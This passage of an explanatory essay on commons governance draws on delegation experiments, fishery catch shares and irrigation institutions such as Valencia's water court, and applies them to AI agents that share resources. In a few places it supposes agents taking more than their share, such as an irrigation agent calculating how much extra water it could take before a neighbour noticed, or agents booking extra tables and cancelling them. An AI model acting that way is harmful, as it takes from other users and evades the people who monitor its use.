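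Committing in advance could help for several reasons. A person who sees someone pay nothing in the third round may get angry or fear being exploited, and stop paying. A delegate with fixed instructions won't. People choosing an agent also have to think about the whole game at once, so the loss at the end matters more to them than it might mid-game. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) also report, in an earlier version of the paper titled *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, that most players said they had wanted to give the group the best chance of success.

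Choosing an agent in advance may also limit the damage from mistakes, because a wrong setting does no harm if the situation it covers never comes up. In *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model to compare people who sometimes make an error during play with people who sometimes choose the wrong ready-made agent beforehand. The groups that delegated reached the target more often as long as the chance of an error was below about 45%. When people programmed their own agents, the chance of an error had to be below about 16% for delegation to do better.

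A personal agent doesn't commit its user in this way if the user can change its instructions halfway through the season. Most players in the experiment didn't want to be committed, and said they would rather play for themselves next time. More of them were willing to delegate again if they had set up the agent themselves.

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 460 people played in groups of four. Each group had a target of 80 and a 50% chance of losing everything if it fell short. Delegates contributed more often than people playing for themselves. But when players could choose among five amounts in each round, about half of the delegating groups reached the target, compared with 91% of the groups that played directly.

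People playing for themselves could see how much the group still had to pay and adjust. The delegates followed rules that their users had written before play began, so some groups paid far too much and others fell short. Payments were also less equal within the delegating groups. When there were only three amounts to choose from, the success rates didn't differ significantly, and the delegating groups paid more overall.

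After a failure, people who had delegated contributed more in an unexpected second game. Groups of people playing for themselves tended to contribute less after failing than after succeeding, but only seven of these groups had failed, so the evidence is limited. Unlike these simple delegates, language-model agents could adjust during play, but that would also let them abandon a cooperative plan.

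### When people know that others use AI

The improvement mostly disappeared in the groups of three people and three agents, even though Fernández Domingos and colleagues had taken the agents from groups that succeeded. People's suspicion of the agents may be part of the reason. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought that humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed slightly more.

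Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play short two-person games in the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player, who still received the money. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People cooperated 49% of the time when ChatGPT made the other player's choice and 56% when a person did.

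Players handed 38% of their decisions to ChatGPT when the other person would know and 41% when the other person wouldn't. They cooperated less when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for the other player, even if it based its choices on that player's own preferences. Cooperation didn't drop when they couldn't tell who was deciding, although they expected others to be using AI. People may therefore show less goodwill toward an agent that discloses it is an AI. Concealing the agent would avoid that, but neighbours who share a canal need to know who is responsible for each withdrawal to hold anyone to an agreement.

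People's reluctance to give up control matters in bargaining too. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently and knew only their own values. They played one game with an adviser that recommended moves, one with a coach that commented on moves they had planned, and one with a delegate that could make moves for them. All three assistants ran on the same model, and players could ignore them on any turn.

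Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 62% of the greatest possible gain, compared with 56% with the coach, 54% with the adviser and 54% for people without AI in an earlier study. The delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. Only 19% of players said they would choose the delegate again, while 44% preferred the adviser. Players changed about three in ten of the adviser's suggested offers, which seems to have made them miss some of the best trades.

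Players who didn't use the delegate for their own offers seemed to benefit when others in their group had access to it. They gained about 22% more than people in the study without AI, though this result is also uncertain. The delegates proposed larger and less even trades than people usually do, and these left both sides better off.

A trade happens only if the other side accepts, so even a perfectly selfish agent has to offer something the other side wants. A boat can take a catch without anyone's consent, so we shouldn't expect the same from agents that share a fishery. Bargaining agents could still help users of a fishery or canal agree on quotas or exchange turns, as long as something stops the users from taking more than they agreed to.

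Evidence is only starting to appear on people who write instructions for language models that act for them in social dilemmas. RC Trust's *when cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) reports the first results of Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis's research programme, which was designed for 3,200 participants. Some participants write prompts for language models, while others set rules, goals or training data for other kinds of agent. All keep full control over how their agent will behave.

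Delegating made people more generous in the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give another, but less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma and two other games where the result depends on both players' choices. RC Trust gives no figures for the size of these effects and doesn't separate language models from simpler agents. Sharing a resource is more like the games in which delegation reduced cooperation, because what a user gains from holding back depends on what others do. The collective-risk game shares that feature but also has a fixed target and a heavy penalty for missing it, which may be why delegates did better there.

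Participants were also more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing for themselves. Someone whose agent takes more fish than the neighbours' agents would see the extra income straight away and the smaller stock only later, so people who judge agents by recent earnings could favour the ones that take the most fish.

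## Fisheries: what slowed the race to fish

Fishing is the best-documented case of self-interested people using ever better equipment on a shared resource. Governments and villages have tried many ways to limit the damage, and researchers have compared thousands of fisheries to see which methods worked. Fishing boats and AI agents both increase what one user can take in a day, although a boat can't reason or negotiate as an agent does.

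### Boats that keep getting better

Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed more than 50 studies of how GPS, echo-sounders, fish finders and similar equipment affect catches. SeafoodSource reports their estimate that a vessel's capacity to catch fish grows by about 2% a year. At that rate it doubles in 35 years, so ten boats end up with the capacity that twenty had at the start. In a UBC press release, Pauly complains that most scientists who advise on fishing policy ignore this growth, because they run short studies and count only things like the number of boats.

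The oversight is dangerous where regulators limit boats or days at sea instead of the catch. In the example fishery from the Gordon–Schaefer model, which has a capacity of 100 tonnes, a limit on days could keep the stock at 50 tonnes and the yearly catch at its maximum of 10. After 20 years of 2% annual growth in fishing power, the same number of days would push the stock towards 26 tonnes and the catch towards 7.6. After 35 years, the fish could not breed fast enough to keep up at any stock size, and only the cost of catching the last few would prevent their extinction. A rule allowing each household one AI agent would have the same weakness, and would probably fail much sooner because a developer can improve every user's agent with a single update.

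The world's fishing fleet also grew between 1950 and 2015, from 1.7 million to 3.7 million vessels and from 25 to 145 gigawatts of combined engine power, according to Saving Seafood (2019). In most countries, the catch for a given amount of effort fell to a fifth of its 1950 level. Even a well-run fishery keeps the stock below its unfished size, so some fall is normal, but in the Gordon–Schaefer model that would explain a halving at most. FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026) reports that the world's wild catch has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s, and attributes this plateau partly to ecological limits and partly to effective management of some stocks.

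### Fleets that arrive before the rules

A fleet that can travel has little reason to spare any one fishing ground because, unlike local fishers, it won't be there next year to catch the fish it leaves. *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (Berkes, Hughes and colleagues, 2006) warns that this kind of fishing can deplete stocks faster than regulators can respond. A small, local stock may disappear before anyone notices a problem, so the paper calls for institutions that restrain fishing to be in place before the resource is at risk.

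Sea urchins in Maine are one example. After Japan's urchin fishery collapsed, demand moved to other coasts, and Maine's urchin fishery boomed and then went bust. The state set up co-management, in which government and fishers share control, but it failed to sustain the stock. The University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries* also includes sea cucumbers and elvers, which are young eels, among the state's short-lived booms.

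Personal agents could bring this kind of mobility to people who have never owned a boat. Small lakes would be especially vulnerable, because agents reading the same good fishing report could send hundreds of anglers to one lake on the same weekend, and few small lakes have rules written for that many visitors.

Local rules may not be enough against outsiders, because a village can try to keep strangers out of its bay but can't control a foreign market or boats that wait just outside. *Linkages and multilevel systems for matching governance and ecology* uses the case of the roving bandits to argue for managing marine resources at several levels at once.

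### How a catch limit starts a race

Regulators can respond to overfishing by limiting the total catch and closing the fishery when boats reach the limit. This can protect the fish, but it doesn't set each boat's share, so the fastest boats get the most.

Suppose 50 boats share a catch limit of 1,000 tonnes and each can land one tonne a day. The season lasts 20 days and every boat gets 20 tonnes. If one owner buys a bigger engine and lands two tonnes a day, the season is slightly shorter and that boat takes 39 tonnes. The other owners now have a reason to buy bigger engines too. Once they all have, the season lasts ten days and each boat is back to 20 tonnes, with an engine to pay for. An owner who refused to upgrade would land about ten tonnes.

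Pacific halibut boats raced each other for fish for years. In British Columbia, the season shrank from 65 days in 1980 to six in 1990. In some areas off Alaska, Mongabay (2017) reports, boats caught the entire limit in under a week, and by the early 1990s many areas opened for only a few 24-hour periods a year. *Slowing the race to fish*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, reports that such races lead owners to overspend on boats and gear, and crews to take more risks in an already dangerous job. The whole catch also arrives at once, so fish that would have sold fresh at a high price are frozen or canned.

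A race also makes the limit harder to enforce. If closing the fishery takes two days longer than planned, the original 50 boats overshoot by 100 tonnes, or by 200 with the bigger engines, which is a fifth of the year's limit. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) adds that fishers with no secure share of the catch have little to gain from protecting the stock, so they lobby for ever larger limits.

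Small daily limits don't prevent a race if anyone can join. Red snapper anglers in the Gulf of Mexico could keep seven fish a day in 1991 and four from 1999. Yet their season in federal waters shrank from the whole year in 1990 to three days in the original schedule for 2017, according to *Modeling the drivers of trip satisfaction among Texas coastal anglers*. Commercial red snapper boats had individual yearly quotas from 2007 and could fish all year. Anglers and commercial crews differ in many ways, but this contrast is what one would expect if people race only when their shares aren't fixed.

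This lesson from fisheries applies almost unchanged to AI agents. A limit on total use, with no individual shares, rewards speed, and agents can act much faster than people. Bots already book up London's tennis courts within a few seconds of booking opening. With fish or groundwater, agents could also exceed the limit before anyone closed access.

### Giving each boat its share in advance

In the 1970s the economist Francis Christy suggested dividing the catch limit among fishers before the season starts. Economists now call this a catch share, a right to a fixed fraction of each year's total. Regulators first decide how much the fleet can safely take, then hand out the fractions, usually based on each boat's past catch.

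*Fair Shares?* (Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified case in which ten fishers each hold a tenth of a 10,000-pound limit. Each can land 1,000 pounds at any time in the season. If the stock does badly and regulators halve the limit, each can land 500 the next year. Nobody else may catch a fisher's share, so there is no advantage in being first.

In most programmes, holders can also sell their shares or lease them for a year. Suppose halibut sells for $4 a pound, and catching it costs one fisher $3 a pound and another $1. The first makes $1 a pound by fishing and the second would make $3, so both are better off if the first leases quota to the second for $2 a pound. Quota therefore tends to move to whoever can fish most cheaply.

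A share is worth more if the stock is healthy. Mongabay reports that by 2017 halibut quota in south-east and south-central Alaska cost about $60 a pound, because each pound gave its owner a catch every year. An owner therefore has a reason to accept a lower catch limit now if it means more fish later.

Catch shares remove the reason to hurry, but an owner can still profit from secretly exceeding their share because the other owners bear most of the damage. The herders on the shared pasture had the same incentive to add a cow. Someone therefore still has to weigh the fish brought ashore.

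Shares are harder to hand out with software than with boats. Regulators can count boats, and a second boat is expensive, but a second copy of an agent costs almost nothing. Shares would therefore have to go to people, with some check that nobody registers twice. Past use would also be a poor guide, because it would give the largest allowances to the users whose agents had taken the most before the rules began. Fisheries have already had trouble with shares based on past catches. Spiegel and colleagues report that some clam boats in the Mid-Atlantic received credit for illegal catches, and a fisherman in the Gulf of Mexico told them that insiders had bought up other people's catch histories before the programme began.

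### Did catch shares save fish?

Costello and colleagues ran the largest test, covering 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below a tenth of its previous maximum. Under this definition, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003. Only 121 had catch shares, and their collapse rate was about half that of the others.

Those 121 fisheries were mostly in a few places, including Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, which may manage fish well with or without shares. Costello and colleagues therefore compared fisheries within the same ecosystems or groups of species, matched fisheries with shares to similar ones without them, and looked at changes within each fishery over time. In the matched comparisons, the fisheries with shares were about seven percentage points less likely to have collapsed. That gap could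 still reflect which fisheries adopted shares. The change over time is stronger evidence. Each additional year with shares lowered the risk by about another half a percentage point, which roughly cancelled the yearly increase elsewhere. Costello and colleagues calculate that if every fishery had switched to shares in 1970 and got the same benefit, 9% would have collapsed by 2003.

Catch is a crude measure of collapse, since it also falls when regulators cut a limit to let fish recover. Costello and colleagues argue that this makes their test conservative, because it counts too many fisheries as collapsed. A more serious problem is that catch share programmes come with a scientific limit on the total catch and some way of monitoring it, while many of the other fisheries had neither. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the combined effect of these measures than for the effect of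 dividing up the limit. Costello, Lynham and colleagues (2010) acknowledge in a follow-up article, *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, that later studies had both supported and challenged their results.

Spiegel and colleagues, who are critical of catch shares, think that most of the conservation benefit comes from the catch limit and that how regulators divide it matters less. They note that the total mass of fish has changed little under American catch share programmes. Legally binding limits can help without shares. After the United States began in 1996 to require rebuilding plans for overfished stocks, those stocks grew substantially more than they would have without the requirement.

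Dividing the limit seems to help people stay within it, at least where they used to race. The Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for catch shares, cites a US government study in which fisheries with shares exceeded their limits only twice, and North Pacific halibut boats, which had been exceeding their limit, came back under it. But along the west coast of North America, *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* found that individual quotas had little influence on how closely catches of groundfish (species that live near the seabed) matched their limits. Boats there took only 57% of the limit on average, so the limit wasn't causing a race for quotas to stop.

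Catch limits alone have a mixed record on the high seas, where no single government can enforce them. In *A synthetic control approach*, Lawson and Smith (2023) estimated what would have happened to several internationally managed fish stocks without quotas. Of the five estimates they considered credible, three suggest that quotas reduced the rate at which boats killed fish and two suggest that they increased it. The evidence is thin because one organisation managed all the stocks, but it is a reason not to assume that agents will respect a quota that nobody enforces.

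### Longer seasons

The evidence that catch shares slow the race is stronger. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith paired each of 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that had not. They compared how the catch was spread through the year, both before and after the change. On average, fishers with shares spread their catch over more of the year.

EDF's *North Americas Net Gains* reports that in 15 fisheries in the United States and British Columbia, the average season fell from 84 days to 63 in the years before catch shares, then rose to 245 days five years after they were introduced. The figures have no comparison group, and EDF advocates catch shares, but a near-fourfold increase after years of decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

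Halibut provides a natural comparison because British Columbia introduced individual quotas in 1991 and Alaska waited until 1995. *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues, cites studies showing that wholesalers in British Columbia sold 42% of the catch fresh before the change and 94% after it. Alaskan halibut was still frozen, and the price advantage of Canadian halibut over it grew from 15% to 70%. In Peru's anchoveta fishery, the largest in the world by volume, the season grew from about 50 days to more than 100 within two years of the adoption of quotas.

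When Birkenbach and colleagues examined all 39 American fisheries, they found that prices had risen mostly for species that people like to buy fresh and had fallen for some others.

A few seasons became shorter. In New England, fishers with shares spread out their cod catch but caught their haddock in less time than before. Birkenbach's dissertation, *More Value From the Same Fish* (2018), explains this with a model in which crews who can take their time over a valuable species catch the cheaper one earlier in the season. A boat can be in only one place, so time spent on one fish leaves less for another. Agents have less need to choose, because they can race for a tennis court and a restaurant table at the same time. Ending the race for the court therefore doesn't free an agent to race for the table.

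### Who ends up with the quota

In the example with 50 boats, four boats could land the whole 1,000 tonnes in a 250-day season. The other 46 were useful only for catching fish before someone else did. Retiring them saves a lot of money, but their crews lose their jobs, and the gains go to whoever received the quota.

Crew jobs on Mid-Atlantic clam boats fell from about 600 to 250 in the first seven years of the quota system. Regulators set no limit on how much quota one company could own until 2022. They then set the limits at 35% for one species and 40% for the other, both more than anyone held. Spiegel and colleagues also describe a New England firm, backed by private investors, that controlled 12% of the region's permitted groundfish catch in 2022 and went bankrupt the next year.

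Newcomers have to pay to enter the fishery. A fisherman in the Gulf told Spiegel and colleagues that making $150,000 a year would take 50,000 pounds of fish, and that the quota would cost $40 a pound. That is $2 million before buying a boat. People who never fish can also own Gulf quota and lease it out. *Taking Stock of Catch Shares*, a review by Birkenbach, Smith and Stefanski (2019), finds that opposition to these programmes continues despite their documented benefits, and that it centres on concerns about fairness and concentrated or distant ownership.

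Catch shares are not responsible for all the losses. In New England the number of boats making groundfish trips fell by 37% in the programme's first five years, but it had already fallen by 14% in the three years before, under older rules. Better-designed programmes also lose fewer small operators. Alaska's halibut rules mostly restrict quota purchases to individuals, require owners to be on board, ban most leasing and cap what one person can hold. They also set aside part of the catch for some Native coastal communities. Owners have found ways around the rules, such as riding along while others fish, and many small villages still have little quota. Spiegel and colleagues nevertheless rate this programme the best of the four they studied at keeping fishing communities involved.

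Quotas can also lead to waste. If large fish sell for $4 a pound and small ones for $2, a crew with 1,000 pounds of quota earns most by filling it with large fish and throwing the small ones back, often dead. Spiegel and colleagues cite a study in which discards of unwanted species fell by an average of 31% within five years under catch shares, though critics had expected more waste. Discards may have fallen because crews who aren't racing can choose where and how to fish. The result doesn't show whether crews also throw back fewer small fish of the species they want.

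Similarly, an agent can book three tables, keep the best and cancel the others, which takes three tables out of availability but uses only one place in its allowance. Counting bookings when the agent makes them fixes this, and it is easy because the restaurant's system records each one. Counting fish as crews bring them aboard is harder because it takes an observer or a camera on every boat.

### Communities that run their own fisheries

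Maine's lobster fishers work off the same coast where the urchins collapsed. They have neither quotas nor a limit on the total catch, so they have no closing date to race against. The fishers from each harbour treat the water nearby as their own. If a stranger sets traps there, someone may tie a knot in the buoy line as a warning and later cut the line. This is illegal, but it has limited the number of people fishing in each place for generations.

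State law protects the breeding stock by banning the sale of very small and very large lobsters and of females carrying eggs. A fisher who catches one of these females cuts a notch in her tail and puts her back, and nobody may keep her while the notch is visible. Under a 1995 law, fishers also elect councils in seven zones, which can put trap limits and other rules to a vote. The rules come from several levels, each roughly matching an area that lobsters and fishers use.

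Lobster landings rose from about 20 million pounds a year in the 1980s to more than 130 million in 2016, then declined. The rules probably weren't the only cause of the increase, because the water also warmed and there were fewer cod to eat young lobsters. Still, lobster fishers had territories and customs long before demand boomed, while urchin divers had to invent theirs during a rush. Lobster fishers also know whose traps they are looking at, because each owner's buoys have registered colours. Neighbours could hold an agent's user responsible in the same way only if the agent had to identify that user.

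Around 1970, about a hundred fishers in Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, were fighting over the best places to set their nets. Ostrom described their solution in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, drawing on fieldwork by Fikret Berkes, who also led the paper on roving bandits. Over roughly ten years of trial and error, the local cooperative listed every fishing site and spaced them so that one net wouldn't block the next. Each September the licensed fishers draw lots for a starting site, then rotate so that everyone gets a turn at the good places. Each boat moves one site east every day until January and one site west every day after that, because the fish migrate along the coast.

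The scheme needs hardly any policing, because a boat at a good site on the wrong day will meet the boat whose turn it is, and that boat's crew has every reason to object. Software could draw up a similar rota for clinic slots or charging points in seconds, and loyal agents would guard their users' turns well. But the rota works because the list of boats is short and nobody can slip an extra one onto it. It also doesn't limit the total catch, so although it solved a congestion problem for Alanya's fishers, it could not by itself save a shrinking stock.

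It is hard to know how typical these successes are. *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries* (2011), by Nicolás Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo, addresses this by comparing 130 co-managed fisheries around the world. Strong local leadership was the best predictor of success, followed by quotas for individuals or communities, social cohesion and protected areas. Formal enforcement mattered less. Fisheries did best when they had at least eight of the features the researchers looked for, so that if one rule failed, others could make up for it.

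All 130 fisheries were co-managed, so the study can't show that co-management beats government control or private quotas. Leadership may also be easier to see in a fishery that has already succeeded. The results suggest that quotas and community control work well together, although people often present them as rivals. Many places also have no alternative to co-management. Hilborn says in a Resilience interview, *In novel approach to fisheries, fishermen manage the catch*, that top-down control "simply isn't possible" in a country like Indonesia.

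Leadership and cohesion are the hardest features to transfer to AI agents. People follow a respected skipper partly because they will keep living in the same harbour. An agent could carry out what such a group decides, but if its user is a stranger who found the place through a search, neither the user nor the agent belongs to the group.

### The state of fish stocks now

According to the Japanese research institute JIRCAS, FAO estimates that 62.4% of the world's marine stocks were fished sustainably in 2023. The previous figure was 64.5%, but *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* (Wyke, 2026) attributes part of the decline to a new method and the addition of more stocks. Sustainably fished stocks supply a higher share of the catch, 72.6%, because larger stocks do better.

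The differences between regions are much greater than the change over time. All 15 of the Antarctic stocks that FAO monitors are sustainable, compared with 58 of 127 in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Among tuna, which cross many national borders, just over 91% of assessed stocks are sustainable. Wyke attributes such gaps to differences in management, but the article appears on the website of the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries as sustainable and has an interest in that explanation. Places with poor management also tend to have more boats and less money, which could also contribute to the gaps. The tuna figures still show that valuable, highly mobile fish can survive modern fleets when countries cooperate, though many small tuna stocks lack the data to be assessed properly.

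Manuel Barange of FAO says that bringing smaller fisheries up to this standard will require cheaper methods, because managing them costs more relative to the value of the fish. Cost is a much smaller obstacle for compute budgets and appointment books, where every request already goes through a system that can log it. Agents could make catch reporting cheaper, but they can log only what passes through them, and a crew can still land part of its catch at night without reporting it.

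## Irrigation: how users share water and police each other

Unlike fishing crews, which rarely need each other's help, farmers on a canal usually need one another to maintain it. The canal silts up and its banks give way without repairs, and the work is often too much for a few households. The farmers are also unequal, since those nearest the source can take water first. Irrigation therefore shows how users with very different power can share both a resource and the work of maintaining it. People whose agents differ in speed or access will be unequal in much the same way.

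### Head-enders and tail-enders

Farmers near the source of an irrigation canal are called head-enders, and those at the far end are called tail-enders. *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (Ostrom and Gardner, 1993) analyses how the two groups decide whether to help with repairs and how bargaining can leave both better off.

Suppose a canal delivers 100 units of water if everyone repairs it each spring, but only 50 if the head-enders work alone. The head-enders could use 80 units. If they take 80, the tail-enders may decide that 20 units aren't worth the work and stay at home next spring, which leaves the head-enders with 50. If the head-enders promise to let 40 units through, they keep 60. Both groups gain, as long as 40 units are worth more to the tail-enders than their labour.

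Now suppose the government builds a concrete dam that delivers 100 units without any spring repairs. The head-enders can take 80 every year, because they no longer need anyone's help. The canal carries as much water as before, but the tail-enders' share has fallen from 40 units to 20.

Ostrom found this pattern in Nepal. *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital to Outperform Agency Managed Systems*, a speech she gave at a conference there, reports that systems with modern permanent headworks, the structures that divert a river into a canal, performed worse than systems without them. Fully lined canals performed well, because less water leaks away before it reaches the tail. Ostrom's explanation for the headworks result was that farmers who no longer had to rebuild a dam together each year also stopped meeting to agree on who got the water. Fees might have given farmers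 at the tail some leverage, but the agencies didn't collect them consistently or spend the money on the canals it came from.

In *Coordination and Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas*, Marco Janssen and colleagues turn the problem into a laboratory game. Players decide how much to invest in a shared canal and then how much of its water to take. In related experiments with students in Arizona and villagers in Colombia and Thailand, Janssen, John Anderies and Juan-Camilo Cárdenas found that upstream players took more than an equal share. If they took far too much, downstream players stopped investing, so groups did well only when upstream players limited what they took.

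A user with a much faster booking agent is like a farmer at the head of a canal whose concrete dam means he no longer needs downstream farmers' help with repairs. Slower users of a clinic's calendar or a token budget do no work that the faster user needs, so they can't gain leverage by withholding it.

### Turns and a water court in Valencia

The huerta of Valencia is a plain of small farms around the Spanish city, watered by canals from the Turia river. Farmers there already followed customs for sharing water when 84 of them, from two of the canals, approved written rules in 1435. Ostrom used the huerta in *Governing the Commons* as an example of a commons that had lasted for centuries despite frequent drought.

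Water reaches the farms along a canal in a fixed order. When it arrives, a farmer opens the gate and takes as much as the crops need, but may not waste any. A farmer who isn't ready has to wait for the next round. As a drought gets worse, canal officials increasingly decide how long each farm may keep its gate open, giving priority to the crops in most danger.

The farmer next in line has good reason to arrive at the canal on time and to notice if the current user takes water past the end of their turn. As with the rotation of fishing sites in Alanya, people watch one another by showing up for their own turns. The canals also have guards.

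The farmers on each canal elect one of their own to head it. These heads form the Tribunal de las Aguas, a court that meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral. Anyone can listen, the parties speak for themselves without lawyers, and the court rules on the spot. The head of the canal in dispute doesn't take part in the decision.

Fines were usually low and varied with the seriousness of the offence and what the farmer could afford. Ostrom estimated from fifteenth-century records in nearby Castellón that farmers had about 25,000 chances to steal water in a year and that guards recorded about 200 thefts, or less than 1%. The guards can't have caught everyone, so the true rate was presumably higher, but it would have to be many times higher for stealing to be normal.

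A personal agent could manage an irrigation turn in Valencia better than its user. It could open the gate on time while the user slept and close it as soon as the soil was wet enough. It would also be good at working out how many extra minutes of water it could take before the neighbour noticed.

### Farmer-run and agency-run canals in Nepal

Valencia is a single case, chosen because it succeeded. In Nepal, researchers have compared many farmer-run canals with others run by government agencies. Ostrom's team began with 135 written case studies, then visited 80 systems to fill gaps and check their earlier work. The database later grew to 231 systems, 183 run by farmers and 48 by agencies.

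For a 1998 book, Wai Fung Lam used an earlier version of the data to score each system on the condition of its canals, the productivity of its farmland, and how adequately, reliably and fairly it delivered water. Ashok Regmi reports in *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal* that farmer-run systems did better on all three measures and that the differences were statistically significant. Their members also followed the rules more often and trusted one another nearly twice as much.

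The gap was widest at the tail end of the canals. In the larger database, 53% of farmer-run systems reliably delivered enough water there, compared with 11% of agency-run systems, although most of the agencies' canals had metal gates and cement linings. Regmi reports that in winter and spring, when rivers are low, three times as many farmer-run systems as agency-run systems had abundant water at the tail end.

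The sample is not random. Researchers may prefer to write about canals that work, and canals abandoned decades ago leave little to study. But missing failures are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because bringing the farmer-run figure down to 11% would require nearly four missing failed systems for every one in the database.

Differences between the sites are harder to rule out. Farmers could build canals only where simple tools were enough, which may have left the larger and more difficult sites to the state. John Ambler of the Ford Foundation raised this concern about size, so the team added larger farmer-run systems and smaller agency-run ones, and the gap remained. It also remained after the researchers allowed for slope and other physical features. They couldn't allow for every factor that enabled farmers to organise in one valley but not in another. Ostrom also acknowledged that some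 farmer-run systems had failed completely.

Farmers can cooperate better on a difficult site than on an easy one. Regmi compared farmer-run canals in the district of Chitwan. Those on the steep rivers that flow north to south need frequent repairs and carry less water than those on the gentler rivers that flow east to west. Farmers on the steep rivers grow less, and their canals are in worse condition. But they follow the rules more closely, perhaps because they depend more on one another's work.

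### Eight principles and a test of them

Long-lasting commons have very different rules. In some, for example, users take turns with the water, and in others they divide the flow. Ostrom therefore looked for what the different sets of rules had in common, and in 1990 she proposed eight design principles.

The first principle is clear boundaries, so that everyone knows who may take water and which land the canal serves. In Valencia, the right to water belongs to the land beside the canal, and a farmer can't sell it separately. The second principle is that the rules suit local conditions and users benefit in proportion to what they contribute. In the Peruvian system of Huaynacotas, farmers contribute to maintenance according to how much land they irrigate. In the Taos Valley of New Mexico, irrigation communities called acequias normally divide water according to land owned, but in times of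 scarcity they make sure every member has enough to survive.

The third principle is that most people bound by the rules can help change them. In Japan's Nishikanbara district, local groups of water users jointly revise their daily operating rules. The fourth is monitoring by people who answer to the users or are users themselves. One Peruvian community irrigates a whole section of fields before moving to the next, which saves water and lets neighbours see what everyone is taking. The fifth is that penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences, as fines did in the Spanish huertas.

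The sixth principle is that users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes, like the one Valencia's court provides. The seventh is that governments don't challenge the users' right to make their own rules. The eighth, which applies to larger systems, is that small groups fit inside bigger ones. For example, farmers on each branch of a canal can look after that branch and send representatives to a committee for the main canal.

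Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 later studies relevant to these principles, including 24 on irrigation. They scored each study from 1 to 5 by how strongly it supported the principles. The average score was 3.73, and irrigation studies averaged 3.92, the highest of any resource.

They also recorded, for 77 individual cases, which principles were present and whether the users had managed the resource successfully. The table gives success rates calculated from their counts. It splits three of the principles in two, as Cox and colleagues did, and each row leaves out cases with too little information.

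| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear limits to the resource itself | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
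| Monitors answer to users or are users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties start small and rise | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap, quick dispute resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government respects users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small groups nested in larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

About three-quarters of the groups with monitors succeeded, but where the monitors answered to the users, all but one did. Cox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two forests in Nepal. In one, local users paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the authorities paid the guards, the users had no part in supervising them, and people had begun to take too much wood by the end of the study.

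These figures probably make the principles look stronger than they are. The same author usually reported both the rules and the outcome, and an author who knows that a canal failed may look harder for what was missing. Cox and colleagues were also based at Ostrom's university and drew partly on her institute's library.

Poor resource conditions can also lead users to introduce monitoring. In a study of 95 community forests in India, those with guards were in worse condition, and the researchers concluded that villagers had hired the guards because the forests were already in trouble. Even so, the studies with cases or data were broadly favourable. The sharpest criticism came from nine purely theoretical papers, which averaged 2.33.

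Other critics accept the principles but think they leave out the condition that makes them work. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued in 1992 that Ostrom's successful groups were all communities of "mutually vulnerable actors", and that this was why they could create and keep such rules. The head-enders are vulnerable in this sense when they need help with the spring repairs, but no longer are once they have a concrete dam.

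### Talk, fines and outside monitors

Experiments can test whether particular rules cause people to hold back. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner ran the original version of the eight-person game in which selfish players take 64 units and the best total is 36. When players could fine one another but not talk, they did so so often that the fines cost more than the group gained from lower use. When players could talk first and decide whether to have fines at all, the groups that adopted them kept 90% of the best possible return after paying for the fines, the best result of any version of the game. But those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, since other groups had the same choice and turned fines down.

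When players could only talk, they saw only the group's total. If it was too high, they scolded whoever was responsible without knowing who it was. Even so, everyone kept to the agreement in many rounds.

A rule imposed from outside can limit overuse less well than letting users talk to each other. Cárdenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran a similar game with villagers who depended on local resources, asking them how much time they would spend gathering from a forest. Players in five villages could talk face to face, while those in another five couldn't talk but faced a new regulation that limited each player to the amount that was best for the group. Each round carried a one-in-sixteen chance of an inspection, and the other players never learned who had paid a penalty. The players under the regulation took more than those who could talk. Because inspections were rare and penalties were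 private, this result doesn't show that strict enforcement would fail.

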